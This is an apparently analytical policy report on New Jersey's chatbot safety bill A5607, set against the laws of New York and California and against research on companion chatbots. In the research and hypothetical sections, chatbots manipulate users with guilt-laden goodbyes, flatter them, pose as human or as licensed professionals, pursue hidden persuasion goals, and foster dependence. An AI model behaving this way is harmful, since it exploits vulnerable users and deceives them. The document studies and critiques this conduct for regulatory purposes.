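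According to the official statement, a provider would have to make sure that its chatbot injures no user. That duty does not depend on how the injury happens. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a depressed man for months that he is a burden to his family, and he stops seeing them and later attempts suicide. He could sue even if the provider had followed every data rule. He would not need to show that the chatbot had used a forbidden kind of phrase, and the provider could not defend itself by proving it had designed the chatbot carefully. New York's list would not protect him, because he is an adult.

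He would still have to show that using the chatbot caused his injury, which would be hard if he had also lost his job that year. The duty also does little for people who are manipulated but not injured. A woman who renews a companion app because it begged her not to leave has lost some money and perhaps some independence, but a court might not call that an injury. Begging would stay legal, and a company could profit from it as long as few users were hurt badly enough to sue.

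Technology companies object to this kind of liability. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, opposed Illinois's H.B. 5044, which uses the model bill's section on liability. It told legislators that their core error was treating AI systems as products subject to strict liability, which holds a company responsible even when it has taken all reasonable care. It argued that the state's fraud and negligence laws already deal with bad actors "without punishing responsible developers." This objection has some force when a chatbot's manner is at issue, since the same warm reply might comfort thousands of people and deepen one person's delusion. But under negligence law the injured man would have to prove that the company was careless, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

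The Attorney General's rules on mitigation could address manipulation before it injures anyone. Providers would have to follow those rules to reduce risks of harm, in addition to conducting monthly assessments. If the rules classified guilt-inducing goodbyes as a risk and required providers to remove them, New Jersey would in effect ban them for adults as well as children. The Attorney General could also revise the rules as chatbots changed. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant, told Giella that regulation should address how companies deploy and supervise chatbots, and should not freeze today's technology, "because the capability moves every quarter." Rules that an official can update fit that advice better than a fixed list, although New York also lets its Attorney General add some features.

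However, the official statement does not require New Jersey's Attorney General to write rules about chatbot behavior. The rules might require only a warning and a crisis hotline. If they were stricter, opponents could object that the Legislature listed what providers may not do and never authorized a code of conduct for conversations. Until the rules exist, a provider cannot know whether flattery is a risk it has to reduce.

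Other laws might apply to behavior that A5607 permits. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The June model bill explicitly preserves such claims.

### Banning behaviors or limiting data

New York's protection ends at 18, so a chatbot could tell a user it loved her once she turned 18 and the company had verified her age. A5607 would allow this at any age, but it would bar the company from selling her conversations with the chatbot and, under the model bill's wording, from using them to choose her ads. New York's list has no rule on either practice. Its one strict data rule is a 12-hour limit on using personal matters, whereas A5607 would let a chatbot draw on old messages for up to two years.

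The groups behind the model bill had a legal reason to concentrate on data. Winters and colleagues write that they drafted it to withstand constitutional challenges in industry lawsuits, and a ban on selling chat logs is easier to separate from free speech than a ban on flattery. In March, EPIC (2026) criticized Maryland's H.B. 952 partly on this ground, telling state senators that the bill, as drafted, would be ineffective against chatbot harms and would expose the state to significant litigation risk.

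For adults, limits on data also have a practical advantage over a ban on simulated affection. Many people who use a companion chatbot want it to be affectionate, and the ban would take that away. They are less likely to want the company to exploit what they confide. Still, the data rules would not stop a chatbot from urging adults to drop their friends, which few users would knowingly choose.

The case for naming behaviors is stronger for minors, particularly in rules that target secrecy, isolation or self-harm, which a company can follow without making its chatbot much less useful. New York's rules on opinions and memory have a bigger drawback, because they would also restrict a good tutor. If New Jersey legislators wanted to add a list to A5607, they could include only the narrower rules.

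### Lobbying over which chatbots count

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are also trying to shape state chatbot safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Such an exemption can help a company more than softer wording on flattery, because none of the law's rules apply to the exempt product.

In New York, the Business Council argued that the bill would cover homework tools and coding, shopping and voice assistants, which don't pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), referred to "chatbots," and the signed version refers to "AI companions." But the final definition still includes general-purpose assistants, so the new term did little to narrow the law.

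The council's argument is convincing for a shopping assistant that can discuss only shoes, but weaker for a general assistant, which can act as a friend whenever a user treats it as one. ChatGPT is not marketed as a companion, yet the lawsuits that Winters and colleagues cite as evidence of harm accuse it of emotional manipulation.

A5607 appears to cover even more chatbots than New York's law, including the narrow customer-service bots that New York exempts. Retailers and banks therefore have a reason to ask the Appropriations Committee for changes. An exemption like New York's, for bots restricted to a narrow subject, would remove little protection against emotional manipulation, though users of those bots would lose the bill's data rules. Limiting the whole bill to products sold as companions would weaken it far more. It would no longer cover ChatGPT and Claude, and a companion app might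 avoid it by changing how it advertised itself.

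## How could a chatbot be presented to users?

A5607 would apparently bar providers from presenting a chatbot's replies as professional advice. Giella describes this rule in a single clause, and the official statement that Pizarro reprints omits it. The January model bill contains a detailed version. It would also require providers to keep telling users that they are not talking to a human.

### Claims to be a professional

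Winters and colleagues would forbid a provider to use any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed professional produced or endorsed a chatbot's output, or that the output is equivalent to a professional's work. They name health, legal and accounting professionals and certified financial planners, and leave each state to add its other licensed occupations. "Letter" probably refers to the letters after a name, such as M.D. or CPA. The rule covers advertising, the interface and the chatbot's replies, so a provider would break it if its chatbot told someone "I'm a nurse," even if its advertising made no such claim.

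The rule's operative wording covers true claims as well as false ones, although the list of highlights at the front of the model bill refers to chatbots that "falsely represent" their abilities. Suppose a hospital's nurses check its chatbot's answers before patients see them. Telling patients this would imply a professional's endorsement, so the model bill, read literally, would prohibit it, even though the statement is true and useful. Adding the word "falsely" would solve the problem and probably make the rule easier to defend in court.

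It is unclear how much of the model bill's rule A5607 keeps. Giella's description fits that rule but does not specify which professions the New Jersey version names or whether it covers a chatbot's name as well as its replies. The official statement describes "content and data privacy requirements," but nearly all the requirements it lists concern data or safety, so "content" may refer to the rule Giella mentions.

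### Dr. Maya, a medical question and a pretend therapist

If a wellness app called its chatbot "Dr. Maya," the model bill would probably prohibit the name, because people who see "Dr." in a health app expect a physician or a psychologist. The provider could print "Maya is not a real doctor" underneath and argue that the name no longer implies a license. A court might still decide that the prominent title implies one despite the small disclaimer. "Dr. Dino," a cartoon that teaches children about fossils, should be allowed.

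Some apps let users design their own characters, which makes it less clear who is responsible. If a user creates the character Dr. Maya and the app offers it to everyone, the app's owner is a provider, and the user may be one too.

In the second example, a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure medicine. It replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these medicines less effective, and suggests that she ask a pharmacist. The rule would not apply, even if the answer were dangerously wrong, because the chatbot has claimed no credentials. The provider could still be liable if a wrong answer injured her. The provider would risk breaking the rule if the chatbot added, "Your doctor would tell you the same," because that presents the answer as equivalent to a professional's.

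A New York bill, SB 7263, would restrict the chatbot's answers themselves. It would bar "substantive" responses that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave them, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. That would protect people from bad advice given confidently, even when the chatbot claims no false title. It could also deny a useful answer to someone who cannot afford a doctor, and companies would struggle to tell which answers are only general information. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* warns that existing cases on what it means to practice a profession concern humans and may not fit chatbots well. The model bill mostly avoids this difficulty because a regulator would look for words that imply a credential and would not have to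 judge the advice.

In the hardest of the three examples, a user types, "Pretend to be my therapist." If the chatbot answers, "As your therapist, I'd like to hear more about your father," it has used a term that suggests a professional. The model bill has no exception for role-play, though the provider could argue that the user requested the fiction and knows that no therapist is present. A cautious provider would have its chatbot ask about the user's father without calling itself a therapist.

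The provider's argument would weaken if the user began to ask sincere questions. Suppose she asks after three weeks whether the chatbot is licensed, and it stays in character and claims fifteen years in practice. It would then be claiming credentials to someone who may now want the truth. But if a novelist requests a scene with a psychologist, nobody would take the character's lines as a description of the chatbot.

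Other New Jersey bills would apply more easily to a chatbot's name than to its role-play. A4733 would stop companies from advertising or representing "to the public" that generative AI can practice a regulated profession, according to the New Jersey Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Statement to Assembly, No. 4733* (2026). A private reply to one user may not count as a representation to the public. The committee approved the bill on 16 March. S735, a Senate bill from January, is narrower. Its caption, in LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S735* (2026), refers only to advertising an AI system as a licensed mental health professional. Violating either bill would be an unlawful practice under the state's Consumer Fraud Act.

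Other states differ on whether to restrict what chatbots claim to be or what services they provide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists Hawaii and Virginia among the states with measures against presenting AI as a licensed professional, and Illinois, Nevada and Kansas among those with limits on therapy or counseling by AI. If A5607 follows the model bill, New Jersey would join the first group. A chatbot could still discuss a user's depression, provided it did not claim to be qualified.

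### Promises of confidentiality

The model bill's rule on professional claims also covers "any representation that a user's input data or chat log is confidential." The two subjects belong together because people expect confidentiality from a doctor or a lawyer. A user who believes a chatbot owes her the same duty may disclose something she would otherwise keep private. If the pretend therapist told her, "Everything you say here stays between us," the provider would break the rule whether or not the role-play was lawful.

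The provider's employees might read her chats to investigate a safety problem, and her husband's lawyer might try to obtain them in a divorce. Winters and colleagues would require a government entity to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a provider to hand over chat logs, but that would not give her chats the legal privilege that protects many conversations with a lawyer.

This part of the rule also applies to true statements. If a chatbot ran entirely on the user's phone and sent nothing back to the company, calling its chats confidential would be accurate, but the model bill would still prohibit it. The company could probably still say that the chats never leave the phone, which is more informative. Calling them "private" would be riskier, because many users would take that to mean "confidential." Giella does not mention confidentiality, so A5607 may omit this part.

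### The notice that a chatbot is not human

Under the January model bill, a provider would have to tell users that they are interacting with a chatbot before it generates any output, every hour after that, and each time a user asks whether it is a real person. The notice would have to be in the language of the conversation, accessible to people with disabilities, and at least as large as the largest other text on the interface, which on many websites would be a headline. The Attorney General would write rules on the notice's form and content and provide a template.

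The duty to answer when asked would also limit role-play. If a user asked her chatbot boyfriend, "Are you real?", the provider would have to show the notice even if she wanted it to stay in character. That limit seems reasonable, since a confused user might ask the question in the same words.

The published accounts of A5607 do not show whether it contains this notice. Neither the official statement nor Giella mentions one, and it would be strange for a summary to include a duty to post information on a website but omit a duty to interrupt users every hour. But the model bill puts the notice in the same section as the limits on professional claims, and the official statement mentions nothing from that section. If Giella is right that those limits survived, whoever wrote the statement may have overlooked the whole section. The sponsors could also have left the notice out because separate bills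 already dealt with it.

The later revision of the model bill does not explain the omission, because Winters and colleagues kept both rules in it.

### A4732 and A4730

Two of those separate bills date from 10 March 2026. A4732 covers AI companions, and A4730 covers businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers. The table compares them with the January model bill, using the example of someone who talks to a chatbot from 8 p.m. to 11:30 p.m.

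| Proposal | Chatbots covered | When users get a notice | Notices that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | All | Before the first output, hourly, and when a user asks | Four, plus one each time she asks |
| A4732 | AI companions | At the start and at least every three hours | At least two |
| A4730 | Generative AI used in commerce that a reasonable person would take for a human | At the start | One |

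A4732's definition of a companion is easy to escape. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732* (2026) defines one as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions or preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Because the bill joins these with "and," a companion app that never asked about feelings unprompted might not need to give notice. ChatGPT may also fall outside the definition, since its maker could say it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

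A4732 also does not define when one interaction ends and another begins, so it is unclear how the three-hour interval would apply. New York already requires a notice every three hours for AI companions, and Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out the same gap in New York's law. A user who sends one message every twenty minutes all day might be having a single interaction or dozens of them.

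A4730 is aimed at chatbots that users could mistake for people, such as a sales assistant called "Jessica" who seems to be typing from a call center. It would not affect a companion that users already know is artificial. For an ordinary business, its penalties could still be more serious than those of A4732, which would carry a $15,000 penalty per violation. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), the state could seek up to $10,000 for a first offense under A4730 and $20,000 for later ones, and consumers who lost money could sue for three times their loss.

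Trapani (2026) reported in *NJ Assembly committee advances package of AI protection bills* that both bills passed their first committee on 16 March as part of a package of five. A4732 then went to the Assembly Children, Families and Food Security Committee, and A4730 to the Consumer Affairs Committee, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A4730* (2026). Both were still pending in late June. In the Senate, the New Jersey Legislature's *S3668* (2026), proposed by Owen Henry, would require a business to give consumers a similar notice as soon as it contacts them through an online platform.

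New Jersey also has an older law on disclosing bots, with penalties that rise from $2,500 to $10,000 for repeat offenses. The law firm Orrick summarizes the law's definition of a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions do not come directly from a live person. That definition fits a fake social network profile better than a chatbot inside its maker's own app, which may not have an account.

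### Do notices change trust or attachment?

A notice can matter a great deal to people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human workers. When customers were told before the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79 percent. They considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its performance was the same. This supports a notice like A4730's, but the effect may be smaller now that people are more used to chatbots.

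Knowing that a machine wrote a message does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the arguments changed their views. The participants read a short message and had no relationship with its source, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots.

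Attachment is even harder to address with a notice, because most people who download a companion chatbot know it is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that this knowledge may even encourage attachment, since people confide in a chatbot partly because it will not judge them or gossip. They warn that a reminder could distress an isolated user by telling her that her only source of support is not a person. Their opinion article does not measure how often this happens. But the hourly rule does not account for this risk, because a timer would show the same notice to a student checking her algebra and to someone describing a plan to kill herself.

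A notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever a user asks are therefore easier to justify than hourly reminders, because both correct a mistake the user might really be making. If New Jersey adopts repeated reminders, the Attorney General could use the power to set their form to test gentler wording, or to have chatbots offer a crisis line alongside the reminder when a user is in distress.

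## What would the monthly risk assessment involve?

The official statement that Pizarro reprints specifies only that A5607's risk assessment would be monthly. It does not explain what counts as a harm, how a provider should look for one, or how much the provider must do after finding one. The provider would also have to post "certain information" about the chatbot on its website, but the statement does not specify what. The January model bill leaves nearly all of these details to the Attorney General.

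### From the rules to a published result

Under the January text, the Attorney General first describes the risks of harm and chooses the metrics that every provider must use. Each month, the provider applies those metrics to its chatbot, reduces the risks as the rules require, and publishes the kinds of information the Attorney General has selected.

Suppose the rules listed emotional dependence as a risk and measured it by the share of test conversations in which a chatbot urges the user not to leave. A company with a companion app would run the test every month. If the limit were 2 percent and its chatbot scored 9 percent, the company would have to change something, perhaps the chatbot's instructions, and might have to post the figures on its website. If the metric were instead how often the chatbot gives out a crisis hotline's number, the same app could pass every month while still urging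 users not to leave.

In Winters and colleagues' list, the rules that the Attorney General must write cover risks, metrics and published information, but not mitigation. The Attorney General could still write mitigation rules under a general power to issue other necessary rules. Without them, a provider might have to look for risks every month but have no duty under that section to reduce the ones it found. A5607's official statement refers to mitigation rules as though they will exist, but does not say whether the Attorney General must write them.

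The publication requirement is also vague. The January text requires monthly publication, while A5607's statement gives no interval. Neither explicitly requires the published information to include the assessment's results. Winters and colleagues clearly want the results included, because they promise "key user safety metrics" in the summary at the front of their bill. But the operative text requires only "information about its chatbot," so a general description of the product might be enough if the Attorney General allowed it.

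### Thresholds, records and deadlines

The January text requires a provider to mitigate "any risks of harm" without setting a threshold for how serious a risk must be. Every chatbot carries some risk, since even a recipe it suggests could trigger an allergy. The duty is workable only if the rules separate the risks that require action from those that don't.

The model bill also does not require a provider to keep records of its assessments, file them with the state or have an outsider review them. The company would assess itself, and the Attorney General might see only what the company posted online. The general rulemaking power could fill some of these gaps. Requiring records would be easy to defend as necessary, because the state could not otherwise check that an assessment had taken place. Requiring an outside auditor would be a larger addition, and a provider could argue that the Legislature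 would have included that requirement if it had wanted it. A5607's official statement does not mention record-keeping, filing or outside review of assessments.

Neither version of the model bill gives the Attorney General a deadline for setting the metrics. New Jersey agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it, so providers could wait many months.

It is unclear what providers would have to do before the Attorney General adopts the rules. The January text requires a provider to assess its chatbot "according to metrics as set forth in rules," so a provider could reasonably argue that it cannot do so until the metrics exist. A5607's statement ties only mitigation to the rules and lists the monthly assessment separately. If the operative text does the same, assessments would begin when the law took effect, and each provider would choose its own method.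 The Legislature could prevent the dispute by starting the assessments a fixed time after the rules are adopted.

### "Risks of harm" or named harms

In June, Winters and colleagues named five harms, ranging from death to compulsive use. With this list, a provider would know what to look for before the Attorney General had written anything. The list would also ensure that assessments cover dependence and compulsive use, which are both likely results of manipulation. Under the January wording, which A5607's statement matches, an Attorney General could leave both out.

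The list also omits financial scams and reputational injuries, two of the dangers that Giella reports from EPIC's testimony. Under the June text, an assessment would not have to consider the risk of a chatbot talking a retiree out of her savings unless that also risked one of the listed results. The older phrase, "risks of harm," could cover her loss. Neither version covers violence against other people, another danger in EPIC's testimony, because both are limited to harm to the user.

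The June revision also weakened protections for adults. It dropped the January text's general duty to mitigate risks, and its duty to disable risky features protects only minors. If an assessment showed that adult users were becoming dependent on a chatbot, the company would have to publish information about the assessment, but that section would not require it to change the chatbot.

The June text requires providers to publish information at least quarterly but doesn't say how often they must assess risks. A provider might therefore assess its chatbot once and publish the same findings every quarter, unless the Attorney General's rules prevented it. A5607's monthly duty would prevent this. The June text does require the published information to concern the risk assessment itself, which would make it harder to publish only generalities. The Appropriations Committee could combine the June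 text's named harms and publication rule with the January text's interval and general mitigation duty. It would also need to let the Attorney General add harms, to cover financial scams.

### California's annual assessment and audit

California has already enacted a duty to assess chatbots, but only for children. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and it became Chapter 190 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

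Companies that operate companion chatbots must comprehensively assess child safety risks every year, including the likelihood of harm, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also show how they tried to remove the risks, as Levy reports, and submit to an independent audit of their compliance with the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*, which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, describes the audits as annual.

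A parallel bill in the California Assembly shows what such an assessment might contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) analyzes the bill's April text, which may differ from the law Newsom signed. Companies would have had to consider children's known vulnerabilities, academic research, data from the chatbot's actual use, and how risks vary with age. The harms covered included foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. Companies would also have had to document "measures to reasonably mitigate" the risks, a more realistic standard than mitigating every risk.

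The April text left the audit rules to California's Attorney General, and audits would have started 180 days after the Attorney General adopted those rules. The reports would have gone to the Attorney General in confidence, but prosecutors could also have seen them, as could researchers and child safety groups that agreed to keep them confidential.

| | A5607's official statement | June 2026 model bill | California's SB 1119 |
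|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | All kinds | All kinds | Companion chatbots |
| Risks to assess | "Risks of harm to users" | Five named harms | Risks to children's safety |
| How often | Monthly | No interval | Annually |
| Who checks the assessment | Nobody named | Nobody named | An independent auditor |
| What the public sees | "Certain information" about the chatbot | Information on the assessment, at least quarterly | Not the audit reports, which are confidential |

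*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a survey of state bills, lists risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports separately, and a state can adopt one without the others. New Jersey's omission of an audit matters most for manipulation. A company can usually recognize that a reply encouraging suicide is a failure, but it has more difficulty seeing harm in a feature that keeps users talking, because that feature may be why the product makes money. An outside auditor is more likely to question such a feature, although less so if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

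Under an annual review, however, a company that released a manipulative version of its chatbot in February might not have its next assessment for ten months. The April text of AB 2023 partly addressed this delay by requiring companies to let outsiders report at any time incidents that threatened children's safety, and to let them see other people's reports. A5607's statement includes no such channel.

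### Is monthly too often?

Chatbots can change quickly, which is a reason to review them often. NetChoice told Illinois legislators that AI systems "continuously evolve through updates, retraining and fine-tuning," and that nobody can predict every failure before release. It was arguing against strict liability, but both points are good reasons to keep assessing a chatbot once people are using it. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data. A company can also change a chatbot's behavior overnight, without retraining it, by editing its instructions. If each monthly assessment used the same metrics, a regulator could compare the figures from before and after such a change.

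Companies do not release updates on a monthly schedule. If a company completed its assessment on the first of the month and released a new model on the second, people could use that model for four weeks before the next assessment. A duty to assess each major update before release would protect them sooner. By contrast, a store's delivery bot with fixed replies would produce the same results every month until someone rewrote the replies.

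The bill could also require a lot of duplicate work. If 500 stores put the same vendor's chatbot on their websites, each store would be a provider under the model bill's definition, and together they would have to complete 6,000 assessments a year of nearly the same product. The Attorney General could avoid most of this by letting stores rely on the vendor's assessment, provided they had not changed the chatbot. It would still make sense to check what a store had added, because its instructions can make a harmless model behave badly.

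Businesses have objected to the burden of much less frequent reviews. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2023, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended its "overly prescriptive and burdensome compliance obligations." The American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026) describes similar complaints in New Jersey about a different group of AI bills. These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern about startups is plausible, because testing a chatbot that has a thousand users may cost nearly as much as testing one that has a million.

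Frequent deadlines can also encourage box-ticking. A company that must finish an assessment every month may run the same tests, fill in the same form and reach the same conclusion each time, particularly if no outsider reads the assessments. It may also avoid looking closely for risks, because a record showing that it knew of a risk in March could help a user injured by the chatbot in April sue the company. Confidential reports, as in California, reduce that worry, but they also prevent parents and other users from learning which chatbots did badly.

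The Attorney General could limit the burden by requiring a short automated test most months and a fuller review after a major change. But if the statute fixes the monthly interval, rules could not waive it, so a retailer with an unchanging bot would still have to do something every month. Arguably, the statute should let the interval vary by chatbot and require attention to emotional dependence, so that this doesn't depend on who is Attorney General.

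### Reading private chats to find harm

A provider can do much of its testing by having staff or software pose as users, without looking at anyone's conversations. Such tests may miss problems that develop over months with real people. To learn whether users are withdrawing from their friends, the provider would probably need to analyze users' messages. The bill could therefore give companies a reason to study intimate conversations closely, even though it is meant to limit what they do with them.

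The model bill does not prevent this. It restricts what a provider may do with an adult's chats but doesn't forbid reading them, and it exempts safety work from its rules on profiling and training.

A5607's official statement mentions neither exception. That is weak evidence that the sponsors removed them, because the model bill puts both in its definitions and the statement summarizes no definitions. The only exception the statement gives for keeping chat logs is retention "required by law." The January text also allows retention "necessary to comply with this Act." If A5607 omits those words, a provider studying how dependence grows over three years might have to delete the oldest conversations. Removing the names may not help, since a chat log meets the definition whether or not it identifies anyone. The provider could still keep its monthly totals.

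The exception for profiling is narrow because it mentions only chat logs. A record that someone opened a companion app at 3 a.m. on twenty nights in a month is probably personal data, but it is not part of any conversation. If the company used that record to flag that person as a compulsive user, it might be profiling them unlawfully, even if it meant to help. The company could more safely count how many users showed the pattern without flagging any of them, which would be enough to assess the chatbot.

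The parental consent rule for children has no safety exception. If an assessment revealed that an account belonged to a 12-year-old whose parents never agreed to it, the company could not process her chats. Read literally, the rule would stop the company from keeping her messages, checking them for signs of danger or even deleting them, which also counts as processing. A court would probably read the rule more sensibly, but the sponsors could easily add an exception.

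The rules could also hinder outside research. Under the model bill, a provider may let a contractor study chat logs on its behalf, but letting a university study them independently might count as selling them, apparently even without payment. Researchers could instead ask users to download and donate their own logs. The April text of AB 2023 required California's Attorney General to set up a way for qualified researchers to get anonymized and aggregated audit data.

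The safety exception may be too broad in one respect. If a company scans chats for safety and tags a user as "dependent," the exception means that creating the tag is not profiling. The limit on using profiles covers only labels "created through profiling," so it might not cover this tag. The company could not use the tag to shape the chatbot's replies without the user's request and consent, because the tag is outside data. But it might be able to use the tag to decide who gets an emailed discount on an annual subscription the day after trying to quit. Adding a sentence to the bill that restricts safety labels to safety purposes would close the gap.

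A5607 would still require less surveillance of individuals than California's SB 1119. Under SB 1119, according to Lecher, a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, so a person or program has to watch each child's conversations as they happen. A5607 would require providers to assess the chatbot, which they could often do using a sample of chats with the names removed. The Attorney General could write those precautions into the rules.

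## Can manipulation and harm be measured every month?

A provider can check its chatbot's replies every month, but it can rarely learn that quickly how they affect people. It can rerun a set of test conversations overnight. Loneliness and dependence may take weeks or months to appear, and by then the provider may have replaced the model that contributed to them. Researchers have used four methods, and the fastest reveal the least about harm.

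### Audits of what companion apps say

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps for manipulative replies to users' goodbyes. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with an app's chatbot, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers checked every reply for six tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, and suggesting that they could not leave without permission.

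PolyBuzz's chatbots used at least one tactic in 59 percent of replies, and Talkie's in 57 percent. The rates were 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had a rate of zero. The headline average of 37.4 percent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31 percent. Flourish's result suggests that a company can offer a companion chatbot without these tactics.

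The audit covers only how an app responds to a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of them. An app could therefore pass a monthly audit of goodbyes and still pressure users at other times. The audit also doesn't show whether a company put the guilt appeals in the model's instructions or the model learned them in training, but a monthly assessment would not need to settle that.

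The researchers also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that tried to make people feel guilty had less effect, with an average of 0.93 messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, which supports calling the tactics manipulative. But spending an extra minute and a half in a chat is not an injury, and the experiment did not follow people after they left.

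An audit like this could be done every month, because software can conduct the conversations and two people can read a few hundred short replies within days.

### Scripted tests

In a scripted test, evaluators send the same prompts to different models, or to successive versions of one model, and count the bad replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behavior: favoring the developer's own products, cultivating friendship to retain users, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. Across 14 models, 48 percent of replies showed the behavior under test. The rates ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the test design is still useful.

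The scores don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the test prompts invite that behavior. In one, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend." The scores are more useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that on a difficult test about emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 for the 15 August 2025 version to 0.976 for the 3 October version. A monthly assessment could catch a similar drop.

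Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots. This is a serious gap for companion apps, where those instructions may create a chatbot's clingy personality. A provider could test its own finished chatbot with the instructions included, so an assessment under A5607 could be more realistic than an outsider's.

DarkBench also uses single prompts, while manipulation often builds up over a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) used longer tests, including a 15-turn conversation about planning a trip, with dark patterns planted at five chosen points and a decision for the participant to make after each. This measures whether people give in to dark patterns, but not how often a chatbot would use them unprompted.

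The largest of the newer studies casts doubt on counting manipulative phrases as a measure of harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative cues, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In conversations about policy, 30.3 percent of its replies contained such a cue with this instruction, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. But the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted on the policy. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change.

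A company could therefore cut its chatbot's guilt appeals by two-thirds and barely change its influence over users. The count would still have some value, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgment is objectionable even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues studied policy, investments and health supplements, and they leave companionship, where guilt may be more effective, for future work.

### Trials that follow users

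Researchers can observe dependence as it develops only by following users over time. The best-known trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

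People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have turned to the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season.

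The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about voice and topic, the subjects of the preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices led people to chat longer, so a comparison at equal use leaves out part of whatever effect the voices had.

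A newer trial did randomize use, by paying people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Feelings of competence and autonomy differed between the groups only at that later survey, so a study that stopped after two weeks would have missed those differences.

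More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the 14-day group (14 percent). This could have distorted the comparison, but an analysis that corrected for it gave similar results. The trial is strong evidence that heavy reliance on AI can displace human contact, but weak evidence about manipulation. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Even an honest chatbot could have this effect, and its provider would struggle to fix it by rewriting a few replies.

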